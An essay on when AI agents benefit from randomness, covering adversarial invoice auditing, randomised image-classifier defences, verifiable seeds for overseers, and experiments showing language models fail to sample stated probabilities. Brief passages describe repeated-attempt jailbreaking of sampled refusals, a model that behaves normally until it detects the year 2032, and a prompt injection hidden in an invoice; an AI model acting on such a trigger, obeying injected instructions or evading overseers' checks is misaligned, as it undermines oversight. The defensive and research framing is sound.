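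Suppose the agent is auditing 1,000 invoices, of which 250 are padded, and must find out whether the padded ones all come from the first six months or all from the last six. If it checks them in a fixed order, a supplier who knows the order can arrange for the first 250 checks to find nothing, so the agent needs a 251st to get the answer. If it picks invoices at random, each pick has a one in four chance of finding a padded one, so it needs four picks on average. Its answer is never wrong, because a single padded invoice proves which half of the year they all came from.

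Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but he objected to the name "worst case". He wanted theorists to speak instead of a superintelligent adversary that can read everything in the program except the bits marked random. Aaronson answered that theorists plan for such an adversary because they can't say which inputs the world will supply, not because they literally expect one.

The two disagreed about when the condition behind the averaging argument holds. If each action's value doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, randomizing can only average those values. If an opponent learns the agent's probabilities and picks his best reply, the values change with the probabilities, and the best probability can lie between 0 and 1, as it did for the guard at 3/4. (The predictor in Newcomb's problem also responds to how the agent chooses, though it isn't an opponent.) Whether randomness helps the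 auditing agent therefore depends on the task. It can help the agent select invoices for audit, because a supplier adjusts his bills to the selection method, but it doesn't help with adding up the columns, where the supplier has no comparable influence.

The case Aaronson had in mind lies between these. The agent's world is unfamiliar and has awkward patterns, but nobody is working against the agent. Checking things in a fixed, scrambled order is usually enough. If the placement of the padded invoices had nothing to do with the agent, an order generated from a published seed would find one about as quickly as fresh random picks. The fixed order fails once somebody uses the seed to arrange the invoices.

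### What the better rule costs

Yudkowsky quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes as saying that a nonrandomised method can generally beat a randomised one but takes more thought. Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, sides with Aaronson and asks whether that much thought is feasible. He calls the averaging result "pretty iron-clad" for an agent that has a probability for everything that might happen, but objects that real agents often lack such probabilities or have to deal with people who do not share them.

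He points out that randomness can help even against an opponent who isn't superintelligent. Anyone losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing by choosing at random. He also describes a trade in which a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. The buyer can't afford any price the seller would accept. But if the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object, each gains $50 on average. The averaging argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one person's utility at a time. Either result of the draw leaves one party worse off than no trade, so that party would refuse if the result were certain.

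His third case is a trial of a job-training programme. If researchers use a non-random rule to assign people to the programme, the rule may correlate with something else that affects earnings, such as motivation. Random assignment protects against such influences, including ones the researchers haven't thought of. A perfectly informed researcher could balance the groups by hand, but researchers run trials because they don't know what matters.

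Steinhardt's argument from software design applies more directly to agents. Engineers build large programs from parts that each work on any valid input. A part that works well only if its inputs follow a certain distribution is hard to reuse, and nobody can tell from a single input whether that condition holds. Every program that calls the part has to supply inputs with the right distribution, and so does every program that calls those programs. A randomised part can guarantee good average speed on every input. An agent that uses dozens of tools in sequence benefits from such guarantees.

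The general form of his question, whether P equals BPP, is one of the main open problems in computer science. P is the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that a program with random bits can solve in polynomial time while being almost certainly right on any given input. The two classes are the same if deterministic programs can always replace randomized ones with only a polynomial increase in running time, and most experts believe they are. But a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) still treated even a far weaker result as out of reach, namely that a deterministic program can solve every BPP problem in less than exponential time.

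Researchers have also asked whether programs need randomness to save memory. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that if a randomised program can solve a problem using very little memory (an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input's length), a deterministic program can too. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the release covered 372 major open problems and that nobody had yet fully verified the proofs. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) mentions that OpenAI later released a claimed version of the memory proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Aaronson (2026) had reported a similar result in June, in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*. Five researchers had posted a deterministic method for pairing up two groups of people according to whom they are willing to date, which runs very fast on many processors at once. Whether such a method existed had been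 an open question since the 1980s.

If they hold up, these results support Yudkowsky's view that randomness is often a substitute for thinking that nobody has done yet. They also show that this thinking can take a long time. Steinhardt expected that if someone proved P and BPP equal, the proof would come from better pseudorandom numbers and not from careful reasoning about likely inputs. An agent can already use pseudorandom numbers by running a randomised method on a fixed seed, without becoming less predictable.

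### Attackers who can try again

Yudkowsky treated opponents as the exception to his rule. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, the security researchers Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued that randomness can make things worse even against an opponent. They studied image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. Attackers can fool these programs with changes too small to alter what a person would see. At the time, several leading defences added random noise to each picture before classifying it.

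Suppose such a defence draws new noise each time and gives the right answer on a certain doctored picture with probability p. An attacker who submits the same picture N times fails every time with probability pᴺ. If p is 0.99 and N is 100, that is about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the defender instead draws the noise once and keeps it, every submission of the picture gets the same result, so the chance that the defence holds stays at 0.99.

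This differs from the guard's situation in what happens when an attempt fails. A supplier is penalized each time he is caught padding a bill, so a small chance of success isn't worth much to him. Someone sending pictures to a classifier may lose nothing by failing and may need to succeed only once.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies 100 noisy copies of a picture and takes the majority answer. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture to work out how often the majority answer would be wrong. With fresh noise, the share of pictures the defence got right every time fell as the attacker made more attempts, but with fixed noise it stayed level.

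They then tested whether the noise had to be random to protect against a more skilful attacker who knows how the defence works and adjusts the picture step by step. They attacked fixed-seed and random versions of three published defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions did equally well once the vote included about five noisy copies. For a defence that adds noise and then nudges the picture towards typical training images, the two versions performed nearly identically.

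The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. It classified 88% of the attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed seed, and 83% when it alternated between two seeds. With three seeds it matched the fresh-noise result. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning. That seems right, but the 21-point drop with one seed is large, and it suggests that an attacker can tailor a picture to a single noise pattern. The two-seed result is perhaps more useful. With two seeds, a persistent attacker can get at most two different answers per picture, and an overseer who knows which seed is next can still predict every answer.

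Fixing the seed has other drawbacks. Randomised smoothing mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. The comparison of repeated attempts also covers only an attacker who sends the same picture each time. If he varies it slightly, each variant may give him a new chance against the fixed version as well. A variant that works once will work every time, on every copy of the classifier with the same seed.

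Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes defences harder to test reliably. A defence may resist the usual attacks because it is strong, or only because the noise hides which way to adjust the picture. An earlier defence that altered pictures at random looked effective until attackers included the same random alterations in their own calculations. With a deterministic classifier, a tester can try a grid of small changes to a picture and see which ones fool it. Lucas and colleagues did this with a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. Of the vulnerable pictures that any of their methods found, the grid found 95% and a single run of the standard attack found 63%. On an undefended classifier the figures were 98% and 92%, so the defence had mostly made its weak spots harder for the standard attack to find.

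These experiments are from 2023 and use small images, but the same arithmetic applies to language models that sample their answers. A model that refuses a forbidden request 999 times in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of refusing it 1,000 times in a row. Testers now often report how likely an attack is to succeed within many attempts as well as on the first. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the benefit of resending the same prompt, but it does little against an attacker who rewords the request, since each new wording is a new input.

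### Checking a rule once

The main advantage of a deterministic agent for an overseer is that one run shows what it will do with a given input, such as whether it will approve a particular fraudulent invoice. If the agent samples its answers, the overseer needs about 3,000 runs without an error to be 95% confident that it approves the invoice no more than once in 1,000 times. For a test set of 500 invoices, that is 1.5 million runs instead of 500. A deterministic agent also can't gamble on passing a test by luck, as the forgetful agent with a random source could, and the overseer can replay its decisions later without a record of random draws.

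The answer holds only for the exact input tested, and next month's invoices will be different. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model could be deterministic and pass every test before then. Hilton warns in *Low probability estimation* (2025) that some failures are too rare for random testing to find but can become much more likely when conditions change.

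ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's principle in support of its plan to estimate how often a network fails by analysing its structure instead of testing it on random inputs. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the analysis shows that the conditions are independent, their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no larger than the network itself, that would let a method without sampling do at least as well as sampling.

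Some evidence for this comes from simple cases. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the average output of plain networks with random weights. They did so without running any inputs, by tracking statistics such as means and correlations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method beat random sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. But these networks were untrained, and the main difficulty is the structure that training creates.

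For now, checking an agent once works best when its rule is short enough to read. An overseer can read ten lines of code that send every invoice from a new supplier to audit and know how the code will handle future invoices. A language model at temperature zero may be just as deterministic, but nobody can read its rule, so the overseer can rely on it only for inputs that somebody has tried.

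## The case for randomness that overseers can reproduce

If a rule is short enough for an overseer to read, a supplier can learn it too. A middle position is to compute the agent's draws from a seed kept secret from suppliers and give the overseer what she needs to recompute them. The methods for doing this suit the invoice audit well, though cryptographers developed them for other purposes, such as settling a dispute by telephone or choosing a committee.

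An ordinary log would not be enough to show that the numbers were random. Suppose the agent takes its 50 invoice numbers from a hardware source and logs them. The overseer can later see which numbers it used, but she can't tell whether they came from the hardware or somebody typed them in. She needs evidence that nobody picked the numbers, so they have to depend on something that was fixed before anyone could know which invoices it would select.

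### A shared seed for the invoice audit

The main tool is a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit string called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash of a known input, but nobody knows a feasible way to work back from a hash to a long random input, or to find two inputs with the same hash. The owner of a secret can therefore commit to it without revealing it by publishing its hash.

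For the March audit, the overseer and the operator (the person who runs the agent for the company) could proceed as follows.

1. The operator numbers the 1,000 invoices and sends the overseer the list, which nobody may change afterwards. Otherwise, someone who knew the seed could move a friend's invoice to a number that the draw will miss.
2. The operator takes a secret A, 256 bits long, from a hardware source and publishes its hash. He can't switch to a different A later, because its hash would not match.
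3. Once she has the hash, the overseer sends him a secret B of her own, also 256 bits long. Without B, the operator could try many values of A before publishing a hash. A supplier with 100 of the 1,000 invoices escapes the audit entirely with about one seed in 220, and a computer would find such a seed almost at once. The overseer can't steer the result through B, because she doesn't know A when she chooses it.
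4. The operator hashes A, B and the label "March audit" together to get the seed. The label keeps the same two secrets from producing the same draws in another audit.
5. For the first draw, the agent's software hashes the seed together with the number 1, divides the result by 1,000 and uses the remainder to pick an invoice. For the second it hashes the seed with the number 2 and divides by 999, since 999 invoices are left, and so on up to 50. The counter stops anyone from quietly discarding an unwelcome draw and taking the next.
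6. After the audit, the operator gives A to the overseer. She checks it against the published hash, computes the seed and repeats the 50 draws.

If the agent replaced even one invoice with another, the overseer's list will differ from the agent's. Suppliers can't predict the seed unless they can predict both secrets, so a careless choice of A does no harm if B is well chosen and stays private. But the scheme can't stop an operator who has both secrets from passing them to a supplier.

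The language model does not need to see the seed. A small separate program can compute each draw and give the model only the invoice number. An instruction hidden in an invoice then can't make the model reveal the remaining selections.

### Coin flipping by telephone

The idea of committing to a secret before the other side moves goes back to *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981). In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads, Alice could say the coin landed tails, and he would have no way to check.

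In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where nobody can reverse the function f. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks that f(x) matches the value she sent. This works only if f(x) gives Bob no information about whether x is even, and Blum was not sure that such a function exists.

Blum therefore used squaring. Bob multiplies two large primes to get a number n, and Alice sends him the remainder when x² is divided by n. With a toy n of 77, which is 7 × 11, Alice might pick 9 and send 4, because 81 is 77 + 4. She could also have started from 2, because 2² is 4. Numbers like 2 and 9 differ in a property that anyone can calculate (the Jacobi symbol), and Bob has to guess which kind Alice picked, which he can't tell from the 4. Alice can't change her answer after his guess, because she would need to know both 2 and 9, and knowing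 both would give her a factor of 77, their difference of 7. Factoring 77 is easy, but factoring the 160-digit numbers that Blum proposed was impractical in 1981. Today's computers can do it, so a modern version would need longer numbers.

By repeating the toss, Bob can make Alice accept a long random number that she can't influence. He can't see the number, but she can prove to him later what it was. In the audit, the operator has Alice's role and the overseer has Bob's. The overseer uses B to force a random seed on the operator, and doesn't learn the seed until the operator reveals A.

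One party still learns the result first. In the audit it is the operator, who can compute the seed as soon as B arrives. Suppose he wants to keep one invoice out of the audit, and it has a 1-in-20 chance of selection. If the draw selects it, he can claim that a server fault destroyed A and ask to start again. A second draw would cut the invoice's overall chance of being audited to 1 in 400. Blum anticipated that a party might stop after seeing an unwelcome result, and proposed that both sides sign their messages so that a judge could make them finish.

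No cleverer exchange of messages gets rid of this problem, as Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved. Suppose two parties exchange messages for r rounds and always end up with the same bit if both are honest. Then at least one of them has a way of cheating that moves the other's result away from 50% by at least

1/(8r + 2).

With 100 rounds that is about 0.12 percentage points, and getting it below one in a million takes about 125,000 rounds. The proof is based on the bit each party would output if the other stopped responding. Before any messages, these fallback bits are independent, so if they are fair they match half the time, but by the end they always match. Each message can close only part of that gap, so at some point one party has information about the result that the other's fallback bit doesn't reflect, and can gain by stopping there.

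Cleve's theorem applies to two parties with no one overseeing them. An overseer can set a rule that she audits all 1,000 invoices if the operator fails to produce A, so the operator gains nothing by quitting. Adding participants also helps. Cleve notes that known methods make the bias negligible when more than half of the participants are honest.

### Proving one draw at a time

Revealing A exposes the whole March seed. That does no harm if the audit is over and April has new secrets, but it is awkward when an agent draws from one seed all year. A supplier might complain in March that the company keeps singling it out. If the operator answered by publishing a seed meant to last until December, every supplier could compute the remaining selections.

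In *Verifiable Random Functions*, Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999) set out to remove this conflict between checking and secrecy. The owner of a verifiable random function keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the owner can use the secret key to compute an output that looks random and a proof that anyone can check against the public key. Only one output per input has a valid proof, even if the owner chose the public key dishonestly. Outputs the owner has not released stay unpredictable, however many others the public has seen.

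Their construction relies on roots that are hard to find but easy to check. The public key includes a large number m, whose factors only the owner knows, and a starting number r. Each input corresponds to a different exponent. In a toy version with m = 77, r = 2 and an exponent of 7, the owner has to find a number whose seventh power leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 77. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that 30 works, but when m is very large, only someone who knows its factors can find the root. Seeing the roots for some exponents does not help with a new one. Further steps turn these roots into bits that look random.

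In the audit, the input could be "March, invoice 417", and the agent would audit the invoice if the output fell in the lowest 5% of the range. The number of audits would vary from month to month, mostly between 36 and 64. A supplier could verify that its invoice was selected at random, without learning anything about the selections for April or for other suppliers.

The operator can still compute all the outputs in advance. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, a technical specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, warns that anyone who knows the secret key can do this, including a third party who generated it maliciously. An operator could also generate one key after another until the March selections suited him. To prevent this, the input should include a number that nobody could have known when he published the key. That number could be the overseer's B or come from a public source.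 Some of the functions in the specification then give an unpredictable output however the key was made.

### Public sources of chance

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has used public events to choose a committee. Each year it picks ten voting members from about 100 volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the method, which resembles the audit scheme without the secrets. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and name some future events, such as government lottery draws. Once the results are known, the organisers hash them together with a counter to select the members, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In an example with 25 volunteers, the first hash leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 25. Remainders start at 0, so the first seat goes to number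 17 on the list.

Much of his advice comes from things that went wrong. Organisers should avoid stock prices, because companies merge, split their shares or suspend trading. If a volunteer turns out to be ineligible, organisers should leave the name on the list and skip it if it comes up, because deleting it could change every selection. The event that happens last should also supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over that event could use the earlier results to work out which outcome to push for.

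Eastlake considers 40 bits of entropy enough for this purpose. That is reasonable when the numbers do not exist until after the list is final, but the operator's A would need far more, because a supplier making a trillion guesses a second could find a 40-bit secret from its published hash in about a second.

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule, so organisers need not wait for a lottery. NIST runs a prototype that releases 512 bits every 60 seconds. It signs each release and includes the hash of the previous one, so that even NIST can't alter an old value unnoticed. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists choosing which officials undergo financial audits as one use. The beacon is meant to prevent auditors from biasing the selection and officials from knowing it in advance. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues,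 2019) is a draft standard for such services that NIST was still developing in January 2025.

The invoice audit might not need any secrets if the agent used a beacon. If suppliers have to submit their March invoices by the 31st and the agent uses the number released at noon on 1 April, nobody can change a bill in response. Both the overseer and the suppliers could then replay the selection. A beacon alone would not work for a guard choosing where to stand tonight, because the attacker can read it before picking a target. The guard would need to keep the draw secret until morning, for example by using the beacon's number as the input to a verifiable random function.

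Whoever runs a beacon could see its numbers early or tamper with them. The drand beacon reduces that risk because a network of independent organisations runs it. Each member contributes part of a digital signature, and the random number comes from the complete signature. Completing the signature requires a minimum number of parts, so no single member can predict or choose the random number.

### What quantum experiments can certify

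A hash shows that the operator didn't change A, but not that A was random. Statistical tests can't prove randomness either, since a good pseudorandom sequence passes them even when somebody knows the seed. Quantum physics allows stronger evidence, which two recent experiments provide under different assumptions.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public randomness beacon run at NIST and the University of Colorado. The beacon gets its randomness from a Bell test, in which a laser and a crystal produce pairs of linked (entangled) photons that travel to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are on their way, each station chooses at random between two ways of measuring. Both stations record their results before light could carry either station's choice to the other. Over many pairs, the results are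 more closely related than they could be if the photons carried instructions fixed in advance, so nobody could have known all the results beforehand.

Each run makes 15 million such measurements in about a minute. The university's computers check that the results contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy and condense them into 512 bits that are very close to uniform. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

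Kavuri and colleagues also wanted outsiders to be able to trace the steps after the measurement, where someone could tamper with the numbers. NIST runs the Bell test, the university analyzes the data, and drand supplies a random number for the condensing step. The university commits to its method of analysis before the test begins, and to the raw data before drand releases its number. Each party keeps its records in a chain of hashes that includes hashes from the others, so one party can't rewrite its history without creating a mismatch. The certificate still depends on the assumptions that nothing travels faster than light, that the choices of measurement are independent of the equipment, that the clocks and distances are accurate, and that the recording devices are secure and record data faithfully.

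*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025) addressed the case of a customer who gets random numbers over the internet from a company she doesn't trust. The researchers, many of them at JPMorgan Chase, sent randomly generated programs, called circuits, to Quantinuum's 56-qubit quantum computer and asked for one 56-bit result from each. They kept 30,010 results, which took 2.154 seconds each on average. Simulating a single circuit would have taken about 100 seconds on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, so a server without a quantum computer could not have produced good answers in time.

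To check the answers, the researchers simulated 1,522 of the circuits and tested whether the returned results were ones a quantum computer would tend to produce. A perfect machine should score about 1, and numbers unrelated to the circuits about 0. Quantinuum's computer scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3. From this the researchers certified 71,313 bits of entropy, using only a 32-bit seed to generate the circuits. The certificate guarantees only that at least 1,297 of the 30,010 results came from a quantum computer, so the rest could have been faked.

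The method produces about one bit a second, and the researchers estimate that the checking alone would occupy Frontier for about 42 hours. The certificate also holds only against a cheat who either runs each circuit properly or simulates it with the best known methods, using at most four times Frontier's computing power. Liu and colleagues say these limits prevent immediate commercial use.

Both certificates give assurance about what anyone could have known beforehand, not about secrecy. The beacon publishes its numbers, and Quantinuum sees the raw results from its machine. In the invoice audit, an overseer who trusts her own B already has that assurance with almost no effort or expense. Certified numbers would be more useful when many people must accept a draw but do not trust one another's hardware.

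### Stolen seeds

A thief who copies the seed can compute every later draw, which a log of past hardware draws would not allow. Giving the overseer a copy of a seed still in use also creates a second place to steal it from.

The harm from a stolen seed depends on how long the seed stays in use. The guard with two targets gained nothing from choosing at random once the attacker knew the draws on a third of nights. If one seed sets the guard's posts for a calendar year, an attacker who steals it at the end of August knows the draws for the last four months, which is a third of the year.

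Changing the seed often limits the damage from a theft, but each new seed has to come from fresh physical noise. Suppose the operator instead hashed the old seed to get the next one, then deleted the old one. A thief who stole the current seed couldn't recover past draws, because nobody can reverse the hash, but could predict future draws by computing the same hash. If the operator generates a new A and B from physical noise each month, a theft exposes at most one month of audits.

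### A generator with a hidden key

A successful replay shows that the agent used the generator correctly, but not that the generator is sound, because a sabotaged generator gives the overseer the same numbers it gave the agent. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, which NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the generator.

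Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. These are points that mathematicians can add together and multiply by whole numbers, with results that are very hard to undo. From an internal number s, the generator computes the point sQ and outputs most of the digits of one of its coordinates. It computes sP to get its next internal number. Now suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. Multiplying the output point by e gives

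e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,

which reveals the next internal number and so all later output. Working out e from P and Q is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have chosen them so as to know it. The missing digits hardly matter, since an attacker who sees 30 bytes of output can fill them in with about 33,000 attempts.

The designers could have ruled this out by deriving Q from the hash of a public string. When John Kelsey of NIST asked in 2004 where Q came from, a colleague on the project replied that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported on NSA memos that appeared to confirm the sabotage. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. NIST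 eventually removed the generator and, Dark Reading reported, told users to switch to another as quickly as possible.

Dual EC was also, in a sense, randomness that an overseer could reproduce. Bernstein and colleagues found that a 2005 patent application by the Canadian company Certicom described the back door as a way to give random numbers to "trusted law enforcement agents". Nobody told users that a key to the back door might exist or who might hold it. The power to predict the generator's output also did not stay with whoever first had it. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Someone had replaced a constant in the software's Dual EC generator, which let whoever held the matching key decrypt customers' traffic.

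The audit scheme avoids some of this danger because it has no permanent master key and the overseer's access is no secret. It still depends on the hash function and the software that runs it. The company should use a function that outside experts have studied for years, and the overseer should run the replay on software she obtained independently. Otherwise the same false result could appear in both the original run and the replay.

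### An overseer who can predict the agent

An overseer who knows the draws in advance could sell them to suppliers. The operator can prevent this by withholding A until the agent has finished. The overseer can then reproduce all 50 selections to check the audit.

The drawback is that the overseer can't stop a bad selection before the agent acts on it. That matters little for an audit, which she can order again, but it could matter for an agent that releases payments. For such an agent, the operator could show her each draw shortly before the agent uses it, with a proof from a verifiable random function, so she would see only one draw ahead. A company that wants someone to be able to compute all the draws could split the secret among several overseers, as drand does among its members, so that one dishonest overseer couldn't compute them alone.

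### Draws that nobody should log

Some random draws have to stay secret even after the agent has used them. If an agent uses 256 random bits as an encryption key, a log of those bits is a copy of the key. Anyone who reads the log can decrypt files encrypted with that key, and a log meant for auditors may have many readers and last for years.

Digital signatures carry a less obvious risk. In the widely used Digital Signature Algorithm, the signer draws a new random number k, called a nonce, for each message. Part of the signature is

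s = (h + xr)/k,

where h is the hash of the message, x is the signer's secret key, r is the other part of the signature, and all the arithmetic uses remainders. The message and signature are public, so someone who learns k can solve for the key:

x = (sk − h)/r.

One logged nonce is therefore enough to forge the agent's signature on anything. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as one way an attacker could exploit Dual EC, by predicting a server's nonce and then impersonating the server.

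An overseer rarely needs these numbers. She can verify a signature with the public key, and record when the agent asked for an encryption key and which service supplied it. If she has to read the encrypted files, the company can give her access to the key under its own controls rather than leave a copy in a log. Some methods also avoid the random draw. The elliptic-curve functions that Goldberg and colleagues specify calculate their nonces from the secret key and the input, so there is no separate number to record.

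The company should also keep audit seeds separate from the seeds for keys. If one seed served both purposes, revealing it after the March audit would expose every key made from it. The operator can derive separate seeds from one master secret by hashing it with the label "audit" for one and "keys" for the other. Revealing the audit seed then exposes neither the master secret nor the keys. Beacon numbers are unsuitable for keys because they are public, and NIST warns against this use on its beacon's page.

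### The seed itself

All these methods need some true randomness to start. Blum assumes Alice and Bob each have a true random number generator. A verifiable random function is only as unpredictable as its key, and Goldberg and colleagues warn that bad randomness during key generation can spoil its outputs. Even the quantum experiments need random inputs. Kavuri and colleagues used hardware generators to choose their measurements, and Liu and colleagues needed a seed to generate their circuits.

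The audit needs only 512 random bits a month, for its two secrets, A and B. An overseer can't replay the event that produced the operator's secret, A, so she can never be sure A was random. Her own secret, B, makes up for that, and she doesn't have to trust a chip to produce it, since a hundred throws of an ordinary die give about 258 bits.

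## Whether language models can randomise on their own or with a tool

In the invoice audit, a small program makes the draws and the language model receives only the resulting invoice numbers. Recent experiments suggest that if the company instead told the model to audit each invoice with a probability of 1 in 20, without giving it a random number tool, the model would probably audit none of them, even though the software that runs it already draws a random number for every token.

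To randomise well, an agent has to work out the right probabilities and then choose actions with those probabilities. If it has a tool for drawing random numbers, it also has to decide to use it. A model can do one of these and fail at another, so it helps to test them separately.

### Carrying out stated probabilities

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. They sent Gemini 2.5 Pro each request 100 times, in separate conversations. When told to answer "1" 45% of the time, Gemini did so in two of the 100 conversations. All eight models almost always answered "0" when the probability of "1" was below one half, and almost always "1" when it was above. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

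The same thing happened in a realistic task. A fragment of genetic code fitted two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments had come from gene A and 1,500 from gene B. To keep the totals accurate, a model should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested worked this out, then nearly always answered B. If 1,000 more ambiguous fragments arrived and all went to B, A's share would fall from 40% to 29%.

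*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports a larger test on six newer models. Three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and anyone can download the other three (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). In each request, Foster named two letters, such as J and F, and told the model to choose one with a stated probability and the other otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and repeated each 120 times for the commercial models and 480 times for the others, varying the letters and their order.

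When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies instead of about 166, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840 instead of about 666. Each model's choices differed from the stated probabilities by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A program that always picked the likelier letter and split the 50% case perfectly would differ by 15.4 points, so the models did no better than a program with hardly any randomness.

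Reasoning before answering raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 points to 18.4. But the models were also unreliable when they answered immediately. Gemma still always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, and Nemotron chose the named letter 56% of the time when the prompt gave that letter a 1% probability.

Models have similar trouble with longer lists of options. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for numbers from 15 standard distributions. When the models gave one number per request over 1,000 requests,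 ten of them failed the statistical test for every distribution.

A fairly small bias can make a sample of 1,000 fail such a test and might not matter in practice, but some of the biases are large enough for an attacker to exploit. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one of the same two servers in 99.7% of 1,024 requests. An attacker who chose the least protected server would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly even patrol and 100% against one that always inspected the same server.

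### Why sampling the words is not enough

Sampling would produce the right mix if the model gave each possible answer the right probability. For a 70/30 choice, the two answers' scores should differ by about 0.85 at a temperature of 1. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's top two scores differed by more than 14 on some tasks. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows. Reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10 on models they ran themselves, the answers still failed the tests, and more of them were badly formatted or absurdly large.

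If a model reasons first, it may commit to an answer long before the final token. Foster told the models to end with a sentence such as "Therefore, I choose J." By that point the reasoning has usually already led to J, so sampling the letter adds almost no randomness. The earlier tokens were also sampled randomly, and two replies seldom have the same wording, but nearly all reached the same conclusion, usually to choose the more likely letter.

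Foster searched the models' reasoning for phrases that described an imaginary draw, such as "lands on", and found them in 82% of Nemotron's replies and nearly two thirds of Gemma's. Yet Gemma never chose the less likely letter. Jang and colleagues had the same problem when they told GPT-4o to follow a sampling procedure step by step, because the procedure needs a random number partway through and the model supplies a biased one.

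Training seems to cause much of the problem. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability each version of the model OLMo 2 put in the wrong place. The figure was 24% after the first phase and rose at every later stage, to 44%. Gu and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 3, a newer model in the same series. When they asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while the version without the later training gave it 13%.

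If a developer rewards a model for one best answer at a time, repeating that answer earns the most reward. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together instead, but have not tested this. The models clearly retain some information about the right probabilities, because when they asked GPT-4o to write the probabilities down instead of acting on them, it assigned only about 3% of the total to the wrong outcomes.

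### Letting the model see its earlier choices

One remedy is to show the model its previous choices so that it can correct any imbalance. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its earlier ones. For a 50/50 choice, five of the six models then chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 of 48 expected from fair coin flips.

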